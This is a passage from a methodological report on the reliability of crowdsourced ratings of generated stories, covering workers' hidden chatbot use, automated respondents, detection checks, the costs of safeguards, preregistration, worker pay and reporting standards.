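Training improves the ratings only if the person who reads it also does the rating. Planted errors have a similar weakness. If a story has the narrator's dead brother drive the narrator home, a chatbot that notices the error will give the story a low coherence score, and the requester will conclude that the worker read closely.

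### AI use in written answers

Most of the evidence on how often workers use models comes from writing tasks. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) asked 161 Prolific workers to summarise abstracts of medical papers, which is laborious for people but easy for a model. They trained a classifier on summaries that people had written before chatbots were available and on summaries generated by ChatGPT and GPT-4. They estimated that 33% to 35% of the workers' summaries were model-written, depending on how they converted the classifier's scores into a total. The estimate is more credible because the classifier flagged 55% of the summaries from workers who had copied and pasted and only 9% of the rest, although it had no information about copying and pasting.

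The researchers then tested ways to prevent language model use with 720 workers in nine groups. They directly asked some groups not to use language models and gave others a hint to use their own words. Some saw the abstract as an image or could not copy and paste. Estimated use was 27.6% with no measures and 15.9% when workers got the direct request and saw the abstract as an image. The hint had no significant effect.

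Asking workers afterwards whether they had used a model was not reliable either. Of 31 workers whom the researchers caught using strict criteria, such as the presence of leftover text from the ChatGPT website, only 11 admitted it.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed some that seemed to be written by a language model. Of those 44, 28 reported unusually fast completion as a sign, and 28 reported an AI-like writing style.

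These figures count researchers, so they don't show what share of answers came from models. People who worry about the problem were probably more likely to respond, but others may have missed it in their own data. Among respondents with more than five years of crowdsourcing experience, 60% had noticed the problem. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in part of the survey itself.

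Fast completion may be a common sign of model use partly because researchers look for it and miss workers who use a model slowly. In the summarising experiment, workers who admitted using a model took 21.9% less time than the others. But when Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave 250 people a survey about drones, suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes and the others about six, although the difference was not statistically significant. A minimum completion time would have caught few of these suspected users.

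Story ratings probably resemble the drone survey more than the summaries in this respect. Writing a summary takes minutes, so a chatbot saves a lot of time, but a careful reader can rate a 150-word story in under a minute. Workers therefore gain less from using a model, and those who use one are less likely to be noticeably faster than other workers.

Xu and Malkin also found a large difference between platforms. On the same five-minute survey in mid-2025, they suspected 8% of Prolific respondents and 83.7% of MTurk respondents of using a model. They counted anyone who admitted it or who copied and pasted in a way that suggested it. About 41% of the MTurk respondents also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that groups were working together or that some people had several accounts. MTurk has closed, but researchers will still cite ratings from its last years, and these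 results are a reason to distrust those ratings.

Blocking copy and paste on MTurk did not make the data reliable. In that version of the survey, 29.4% of the responses were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. Xu and Malkin estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used a model.

### Tasks where workers only click ratings

No study appears to have measured how often workers use a language model when they only have to click ratings. Ratings lack the usual signs of model use, such as pasted text and a recognisable style. Xu and Malkin could not tell whether the workers they suspected of using a model had used it to answer multiple-choice questions.

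One result suggests that many of the workers suspected of using language models did not use them for every question. The survey included a multiple-choice question to check that people had understood a paragraph. ChatGPT 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 all answered it correctly when the researchers tried them, but only 67.4% of the suspected users did, compared with 90.9% of everyone else. Perhaps these workers had a model write their open answers and clicked through the rest without much thought. If so, careless clicking may still be a bigger problem than chatbots for requesters who collect only ratings.

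Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, come closest to measuring how often workers use chatbots for ratings. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched the times of the chats to 712,930 Prolific submissions. They then used a language model to identify submissions in which ChatGPT had supplied or materially added to an answer, and found 7,100 (1.00%). Of these, 52.6% involved choices, ratings or exact answers, so workers evidently use chatbots even for questions that need no writing.

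These figures can't be turned into a rate for rating tasks, because the paper does not report how many of the 712,930 submissions asked for ratings, and the 52.6% also includes quiz answers and calculations. The overall rate of 1% is uncertain too. It may be too low because it leaves out other chatbots, which 76.5% of these workers used more than once a month, or too high because it comes from regular ChatGPT users, who probably get more help than the average worker. Assistance was also more likely in longer tasks, so workers may be more likely to get help with a block of 20 stories than with a single story.

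Of the 408 workers, 68.4% had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but 21 people accounted for 64.1% of the assisted submissions. This is a reason to keep the item cap. In a study with 600 ratings and a cap of 20, a worker who uses a chatbot for everything can supply at most 3.3% of the data from one account.

### Automated respondents and identity checks

Westwood (2025) showed in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* that fully automated respondents can pass standard survey checks. In 2026, two teams tried to find out how many such respondents take part in real studies.

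In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first gave their detection tests to 211 people in person to measure how often the tests wrongly flagged a human. They then surveyed people through seven online sources and flagged anyone who failed at least one of the five best tests. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes the other study, by Andrew Gordon of Prolific and colleagues, which covered 13 companies and used Prolific's own detector. The table compares the results of both studies with the earlier estimates.

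| Study | What the researchers counted | MTurk | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Summaries probably written by a model | – | 33% to 35% (Prolific) |
| Xu and Malkin | Respondents suspected of using a model | 83.7% | 8% (Prolific) |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions with help from ChatGPT | – | 1.0% (Prolific) |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | Respondents who failed a test for automation | 41% | 6% (Prolific) to 19.6% (Qualtrics); 2.4% in person |
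| Gordon and colleagues | Responses probably not from a human | about 16% | under 1% (12 companies together) |

The Prolific figures conflict less than they seem to, because a third of workers may use a model for a tedious writing job while hardly any use one for most other studies. The 6% failure rate on a test for automation is not significantly higher than the 2.4% rate among people tested in person, and some of the 6% may have been humans who pasted in text or looked up answers.

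Prolific funded the Gordon study, and Westwood told Retraction Watch that nobody outside the company can verify its detector. The study's low figure for most companies is therefore weaker evidence than its finding that MTurk was far worse than the rest, which the two independent comparisons also found. Gordon believes that most of the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripts, because the answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension.

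Platforms now try to verify people before and after they join. *Prolific in 2025* (Sinha, 2025) reports that each new participant goes through more than 50 identity and behavioural checks, which 55% pass. The company also occasionally asks for video selfies, monitors behaviour during studies and lets researchers automatically reject exceptionally fast submissions. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that such long-term tracking makes staying on Prolific or CloudResearch much harder for an automated account than passing a single survey. One author works for Prolific and another used to advise it. However, Robinson reports in *The Bots Have Arrived* that CloudResearch has detected fully automated agents attempting surveys on its platforms.

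Identity checks establish who holds an account, but not whether that person or a chatbot chose a coherence rating. Prolific's free tool for spotting AI-written answers has a precision of 98.7% by the company's own figures, so about one flagged answer in 77 would be a false alarm. Precision doesn't measure how many AI-written answers the tool misses. Sehgal and colleagues also point out that the tool screens only open-ended questions.

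Researchers rarely penalised workers who used language models. In the matched ChatGPT records, they approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, about the same rate as for the rest. They approved all 60 assisted submissions that had a recorded payment decision and came from tasks whose instructions clearly banned AI.

### A model's opinion recorded as a reader's

If workers use language models to evaluate generated stories, a study meant to find out what people think of the stories may report one model's ratings of another model's writing, or even of its own, as the judgment of human readers. By contrast, a requester who wants a receipt transcribed loses nothing if a worker uses a chatbot and the total is right. Misreporting of this kind could affect many studies, since 58 of the 100 experienced researchers whom Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed had used crowd workers to evaluate model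 outputs.

Careless clicking and copied model ratings distort a comparison differently. Suppose a share p of the ratings comes from a model, and the rest come from readers:

measured difference = (1 − p) × readers' difference + p × model's difference

In this hypothetical study, readers score human stories 0.4 points above generated ones, but some workers use a chatbot that scores generated stories 0.6 points above human ones. The table compares the effect of these workers with that of workers who click without reading, whose scores for the two kinds of story are the same on average.

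| Share of ratings not from readers | Human lead with careless clicks | Human lead with a model's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 40% | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| 60% | 0.16 | −0.20 |

A model's ratings can reverse the human lead, whereas careless clicks on average only shrink it. At the 1% rate that Sehgal and colleagues found, the effect would be negligible. At the rate of about a third in the summarising task, the human lead would almost disappear.

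Zhang, Walatka and colleagues saw a large shift of this kind in real ratings. They asked respondents how ethical it is to complete online surveys with AI. The average rating was 2.33 in the MTurk sample and 0.86 among people tested in person. After the researchers removed everyone who had failed a detection test, the MTurk average fell to 1.22 and no longer differed significantly from the in-person average. This is an extreme case, because anyone who completes surveys with AI has an obvious reason to call it ethical.

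Copied ratings can also make the data look more reliable. Suppose alpha is 0.10 among real readers, and half the workers then switch to copying identical scores from one chatbot. If those scores agree with the readers' only as well as the readers agree with each other, and have a similar average and spread, alpha rises to about 0.33. Removing the workers who agreed least with the rest would then mostly remove people who had read the stories. Real chatbots vary their answers somewhat, so the rise would be smaller, but evidence suggests their output is unusually uniform. Veselovsky and colleagues found that summaries their classifier attributed to a model scored 45.6% on a measure of similarity, compared with 27.1% for those it attributed to people.

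### When a model rates better than the crowd

Some researchers would reply that a chatbot's rating may be better than the worker's own. A respondent to the Velutharambath survey wrote that untrained crowd workers are "increasingly worse than LLMs at performing many of these tasks".

On 50 summary questions with right answers, which Zhang and colleagues checked against experts, GPT-4 came much closer to the experts than any group of crowd workers did. The older GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT also clearly beat the workers, each with a correlation of 0.73.

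GPT-4 dates from 2023, and models have improved greatly since then. Gordon told Retraction Watch that the three AI chatbots his team ran through its 2026 survey outperformed people on nearly all measures of data quality. Those measures covered skills such as comprehension and consistency, not the ability to judge a story, but many poor crowd ratings come from failures of comprehension or consistency.

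This is a good reason for a requester to consider using a model openly. She can then choose the model and the instructions, report both, and compare the model's ratings with those of experts before relying on them. If crowd workers use models instead, she pays human wages for model output without knowing which models or instructions produced it, or what share of the ratings came from real readers.

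The case for using a model's ratings is much weaker when the question is whether people enjoy a story. Trained writers and ordinary readers often prefer different texts, so a model that matched trained writers perfectly could still be wrong about ordinary readers. Its ratings might predict what readers would choose, but a requester could check this only by asking people who had read the stories themselves.

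## Using the safeguards together: conflicts, costs and a worked design

A requester who needs human readers could apply all four safeguards at once, but each affects how many workers the others require, and together they can cost several times as much as the ratings themselves.

### Where the safeguards get in each other's way

A low cap spreads the work over more people, and each of them needs training. If every worker rates ten practice stories, the low end of the teachers' estimate, then:

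practice ratings = total ratings ÷ cap × 10

The table applies this to a study with 1,200 ratings, at the 24 cents per rating that Karpinska and colleagues paid, including MTurk's fee. The last column gives the number of people who would have to take a qualification task if 13% passed, as in Zhang and colleagues' first round of screening.

| Cap | Workers needed | Practice ratings | Cost of practice | People who must take the test |
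|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 | 1,200 | $288 | 923 |
| 20 | 60 | 600 | $144 | 462 |
| 50 | 24 | 240 | $58 | 185 |

With a cap of 10, half of what workers read would be practice. A cap of 50 would make training and testing much cheaper, but as few as 24 people would then decide the result. With the illustrative values used earlier for differences between workers, the standard error of each system's average would be 0.13, compared with 0.07 for 120 workers.

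A strict test can leave too few workers for a low cap. Only 12 people passed both of Zhang and colleagues' screening stages, and with a cap of 20 ratings each they could supply 240 of the 1,200 ratings. Finding them cost $514, or about $43 each, so finding the 60 workers needed would cost about $2,570 before anyone rated a story for the study.

Time filters leave gaps in the data because some items lose too many ratings. If 400 stories have three ratings each and a filter removes 42% of the ratings at random, about 30 stories would lose all their ratings. Buying five ratings per story from the start would still leave about a third of the stories with fewer than three. The statistical filter MACE left similar gaps in Zhang and colleagues' data.

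It is cheaper to replace ratings as the filter removes them. This is easiest when each worker rates a fixed block of stories, because the requester can give a rejected worker's whole block to someone new. Replacing whole blocks also keeps the comparison between systems balanced, whereas a filter that removes single ratings might delete a worker's score for one system's story and keep their score for the other's.

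Fixed blocks, however, make the time filter less reliable. If 20 stories form one submission, the platform records only one start and one end time, so a worker who skims 19 stories and takes a phone call during the last one may look careful. The requester then needs her own task page to record the time spent on each story.

### Fixing the rules before collecting ratings

The more safeguards a study has, the more ways there are to analyse its data. Three possible time limits, two pass marks and the choice of whether to remove outliers give 12 versions of the same comparison. A researcher who looks at all 12 may come to believe that the most favourable one used the most sensible filter. The statisticians Gelman and Loken call this problem, in which researchers make each choice after seeing the data, a "garden of forking paths", a term that van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) also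 use in *Preregistering NLP research*.

Their remedy is preregistration. Before collecting data, researchers enter their hypotheses, design and analysis plan on a website that adds a time stamp. On one common form, they state exactly how they will exclude observations and what will determine the sample size. Both details matter here because a researcher who keeps replacing removed ratings could stop when her own system is ahead.

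For a story study, the registered rule could be to exclude every worker whose median time per story is under 40 seconds, give that worker's block to someone new, and stop once every story has three valid ratings. The researcher would not look at the systems' average ratings until then.

Researchers can't anticipate everything when they preregister a study. If the filter removes 72% of the ratings, as it did in one of the 2021 runs, the instructions may be at fault and the researcher may have to change the plan. Van Miltenburg and colleagues accept such changes if the final paper reports and explains them. They also admit that a dishonest researcher could register a study after running it. At the time, a search of the field's main archive found only four papers that mentioned preregistration.

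Badly chosen exclusions are common enough to worry about. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (Thomson, Reiter and Belz, 2024) reports problems found while arranging repeats of published experiments. Three of the six experiments selected systematically had excluded people or ratings inappropriately. In some papers, researchers dropped participants whose answers seemed too far from what they expected, without recording what counted as too far. In another case, the researchers kept the complete ratings of only the participant they considered most experienced.

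One team removed every rating more than one median absolute deviation from the item's median. The median absolute deviation measures how far ratings typically lie from the median, and the usual cut-off is three deviations. Thomson and colleagues illustrate the effect with four people's fluency ratings of three sentences. The one-deviation rule removes 3 of the 12 ratings, which raises Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, from −0.20 to −0.01. The usual rule removes none. Thomson and colleagues doubt that it makes sense to look for outliers among four ratings at all.

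### A study with 1,200 ratings

Suppose a requester wants to compare two story-writing systems on 200 prompts, with three ratings of each story, for a total of 1,200 ratings. She caps each worker at 20 ratings, so she needs at least 60 workers. The figures below are illustrative and based on published rates from different tasks on MTurk, which has closed, so the proportions are more useful than the dollar amounts.

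| Plan | Ratings bought for the study | Cost of screening | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap only | 1,200 | – | $288 |
| Cap and time filter, replacing lost ratings | 2,069 | – | $497 |
| Cap and qualification task | 1,200 | $646 | $934 |
| Cap and a paid trial of five stories | 1,200 | $124 | $412 |

The time filter is expensive because the replacement ratings also have to pass it. If 42% of all ratings fail, the requester has to buy 1,200 ÷ 0.58 = 2,069 ratings to keep 1,200. The 42% is the least certain number in this calculation. Karpinska and colleagues saw losses of 20% and 72% in individual runs, which would bring the total to $360 and $1,029 respectively. But they didn't cap how many stories each worker could rate, and their fast workers often rated the most, so a study with a cap might lose less than 42%.

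For the qualification task, 462 people take the test at $1.40 each, including fees, and 60 pass. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that everyone who passes comes back and rates all 20 stories. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 19 of the 26 people who qualified started the next task. At that rate, the requester would have to test 632 people, and the total cost would reach $1,172. The requester would also still need the time filter, since one of the 12 workers who passed everything turned out to be rushing.

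A $1.40 test would pay for itself by avoiding the time filter's losses only if at least 40% of the people who took it passed. With a lower pass rate, the test could still be worth the money if it caught people who read slowly and judge badly, but the requester would need evidence that it does.

In the last plan, 103 workers each rate five trial stories at the normal price, and the requester invites only those who pass. If the trial removed the same 42% as the time filter, it would save money because the requester would pay for five ratings from each careless worker instead of 20. The trial would also give everyone some practice. The real saving would be smaller, since some workers will read the trial stories carefully and hurry later. If the requester had to replace another 10% of the ratings during the study itself, the total would rise to about $458, still less than with the time filter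 alone.

Showing both systems' stories for a prompt side by side would make every plan slightly cheaper at the 2021 prices. At 42 cents a pair, including the fee, the 1,200 ratings would cost $252. The cap of 20 stories would become a cap of ten pairs, and the requester would have to set a new minimum time for reading two stories.

Three English teachers hired on the 2021 terms would supply all 1,200 ratings for $375, less than any plan in the table except the cap alone. The crowd designs therefore make sense mainly for requesters who want ratings from many ordinary readers.

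### Reusing the workers who passed

A time filter costs money in every study, but a requester who keeps a list of the workers who passed her test can invite them to later studies. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (Kummerfeld, 2021) recommends this approach, which an earlier team called controlled crowdsourcing. A broad group of workers does a short first task, and only those who do well take part in the main one.

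Whether the list saves money depends on how many people return. Zhang and colleagues invited 12 workers to their later rating task. All accepted, but only eight finished within a week. The next table gives the total cost of repeating the 1,200-rating study, first if everyone on the list returns each time and then if the requester has to replace a third of them before each new study.

| Studies | Time filter | Qualification task, everyone returns | Qualification task, a third replaced each time |
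|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $497 | $934 | $934 |
| 4 | $1,986 | $1,798 | $2,444 |
| 10 | $4,966 | $3,526 | $5,465 |

If every worker returns, the test becomes cheaper than the time filter with the fourth study. If a third drop out each time, the test never becomes cheaper, because finding 20 replacements costs $215 and the time filter's losses cost $209. A third is probably too pessimistic for a task with 20 short stories, since Zhang and colleagues' workers had a much longer task. If 10% dropped out per study, the test would be cheaper from the fifth study on.

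Reusing workers across studies also eases the conflict between item limits and practice. A worker who rates 20 stories in each of five studies gets practice on 100 stories without exceeding a limit of 20 per study.

The disadvantage of reusing a list of workers is that the same people's tastes affect every result. If the 60 workers on the list like ornate prose more than most readers do, all ten studies will favour systems that write it, and their agreement will look like replication. Kummerfeld notes that selecting workers by their performance on a first task may give a biased sample, which matters most for subjective questions. Returning workers may also remember the stories or guess what the requester is testing. A requester could reduce these problems by recruiting some new workers for each study and checking whether they rank the systems the same way as the returning workers.

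### The cost to workers

The qualification task looks affordable in these calculations mainly because it paid so little. Workers earned $1 for about half an hour, or $2 an hour according to Zhang and colleagues' cost table. In their ethics section, they state that all experiments followed fair wage standards. The 174 people who did not qualify earned nothing more, while those who went on to the endurance task earned $7.50 an hour for it.

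At $14 an hour, the minimum that Karpinska and colleagues aimed for, each test would cost $9.80 with the same 40% fee, and testing 462 people would cost about $4,500. A requester would not choose this plan for 1,200 short ratings. People would spend about 231 hours taking the test and only about 17 hours rating the stories, at the 50 to 55 seconds per story assumed in 2021. A test for a job this small should take a few minutes.

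Workers may need months of work on other tasks to meet a requirement for a long approval history. Kummerfeld looked at advice from Amazon, researchers and workers' forums, and found that requesters commonly asked for at least 5,000 approved HITs. Workers on Reddit reported taking from a month to a year to reach that number, with a median of 2.25 months. At 20 hours a week, the median amounts to almost 200 hours, or 140 seconds per HIT.

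The paper's abstract calls this 2.25 months of full-time effort, but 2.25 months at 20 hours a week is closer to five full-time weeks. The estimate also rests on a handful of posts by people who chose to share their progress. Even so, the work was poorly paid. Kummerfeld cites a median wage of $2.54 an hour across MTurk and $4.14 for tasks that required a minimum number of approved HITs. A requester who pays well but admits only workers with 5,000 approvals therefore relies on low-paid work for other requesters to screen her workers.

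To test whether workers' approval history predicts good work, Kummerfeld gave two tasks to US workers in 15 groups, defined by number of approved HITs and approval rate. Most groups had 14 or 15 workers per task. In one task, 216 workers marked every mention of two people or things in a 244-word document. In the other, 224 workers judged how positive or negative ten short texts were. Kummerfeld compared their responses with existing answers to both tasks.

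Workers with approval rates below 99% tended to do poor work on both tasks. On the first, fewer than 25% of them reached the target score. Among workers with rates of 99% or more, those with more approved HITs did better on the first task, but on the second, the groups with the fewest and the most approved HITs did better than those in between. Kummerfeld concludes that requesters could lower the minimum to 2,500 approved HITs without much loss of quality, and that whether they can go lower depends on the task.

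With about 15 people in a group, one person changes the result by nearly seven percentage points, so the exact threshold is uncertain. Many workers also opened the first task but declined it. This happened 657 times, more often in the groups that performed well. Experience may partly have taught workers which tasks to avoid.

These results are compatible with the 2021 story ratings, where approval filters made no clear difference. Karpinska and colleagues' main runs required only a 90% approval rate, while Kummerfeld found lower quality among workers with rates below 99%. Both of Kummerfeld's tasks also had accepted answers, unlike the story ratings. In 2021, the time filter still removed many ratings from workers who had met the strictest approval requirements, so a long record may help select capable workers without ensuring that they try.

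### Rejecting work on doubtful evidence

Under the plan with a time filter, the requester pays $209 for 869 ratings that she throws away. She could save that money by rejecting the work, and some requesters rejected a lot of work. Huynh and colleagues found reviews of 72 requesters on a site where MTurk workers rated them. Workers had reported rejections by ten of the 72, and four of those ten had rejection rates above 25%.

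A drop in approval rate can hurt a worker more than the lost fee. Suppose a worker has 1,000 approved HITs and no rejections, and a requester then rejects 20 story ratings submitted as separate HITs. The worker's approval rate falls to 98%. Getting back to 99% takes another 980 approvals in a row, or 38 hours of work at 140 seconds each. If the worker had submitted all 20 ratings as a single HIT, the rejection would have cost the same fee but barely changed the approval rate.

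Rejecting work for being done too quickly is a harsh penalty, because a time limit often flags the wrong people. Suppose that 80 of 100 workers read carefully and 20 do not. If the limit flags 5% of the careful workers and 60% of the careless ones, it flags four careful workers and 12 careless ones. Excluding all 16 from the analysis loses four people's good ratings, but rejecting their work would also punish those four for reading fast.

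Suspected use of a language model is even weaker evidence when workers only click ratings, because there is no text to examine. According to Huynh and colleagues, Amazon advised paying and reporting even those accounts that a requester was sure were bots. Zhang and colleagues did not reject anyone's work, even that of the 62 people who failed the attention check.

A requester can reasonably refuse payment for an empty form or an obvious repeat entry if the instructions warned workers about it. When a threshold decides which ratings are discarded, she should budget to pay everyone, including the workers whose ratings she discards.

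### What a study should report

Readers can judge a safeguard only if they know what it removed. The most detailed form for recording such information is the Human Evaluation Datasheet (*HEDS 3.0*; Belz and Thomson, 2025), which researchers are meant to complete before an experiment as part of a preregistration and update afterwards. It covers much of what a crowd study needs to report, but it has no separate questions for some of the most useful numbers.

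| Subject | What to report | What HEDS 3.0 asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Time filter | How the study measured time, the limit, when the researchers set it, and the share of workers and ratings removed | Details of quality checks, in a text box; nothing specific on observed time or the share removed |
| Item cap | The cap, the number of workers, and how many items each rated | The number of evaluators; no question on a cap or the spread of items |
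| Test | The questions, the pass mark, the pay, and how many people took and passed it | Whether evaluators must be native speakers, and details of other checks; no question on the pass rate |
| Training | The full text, the practice items and feedback, and how many people left | A description of training and practice |
| Exclusions | The rules and the results with and without them | Whether the study excluded people or ratings, and the method; no question on results without exclusions |

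The datasheet's count of evaluators can mislead readers of a heavily filtered study, because researchers must leave out anyone they later excluded. If 103 people took part and 43 failed the time filter, the researchers would report 60. They would have to mention the other 43 in the text box about quality checks. On the form, researchers also state whether they paid participants, but not how much.

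*On the State of Reporting in Crowdsourcing Experiments* (Ramírez, Sayin and colleagues, 2021) fills some of these gaps with a checklist based on an analysis of 171 papers and interviews with ten experienced researchers. The checklist includes the criteria for rejecting work, checks after the task such as a minimum time, the dates of the experiment, and how the researchers dealt with returning workers and dropouts. Dropouts matter when different workers rate different systems. If impatient workers leave because one system's stories are dull, the patient workers who remain may rate that system more kindly.

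The design should list pay as a separate figure, calculated from observed working time, including time spent on the test and the training. Only 29% of the papers that Mei and colleagues checked by hand gave any information about payment. None used a power analysis, which estimates how many ratings a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

Researchers can easily report results with and without a time filter, because the removed ratings still exist. If system A leads by 0.31 points with the filter and 0.24 without it, readers can disagree about the 40-second limit and still accept that A did better. If the filter changes which system leads, the conclusion depends on the filter, and researchers should report this in the main text.

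Screening raters beforehand makes this comparison impossible, because those who fail never rate the study's stories. A requester could invite ten of them, chosen at random, to rate one block each and keep their 200 ratings out of the main analysis. This would cost $48 at 24 cents a rating, and would show whether the people she turned away would have rated the systems differently.

Sharing the individual ratings, with times and a code for each worker, lets other researchers try their own filters. The codes need to be new because, as Thomson and colleagues warn, MTurk's worker IDs are not anonymous. They also cite a review of medical trials submitted to one journal, which found flaws in 44% of trials that supplied individual patient data and 2% of those that did not.
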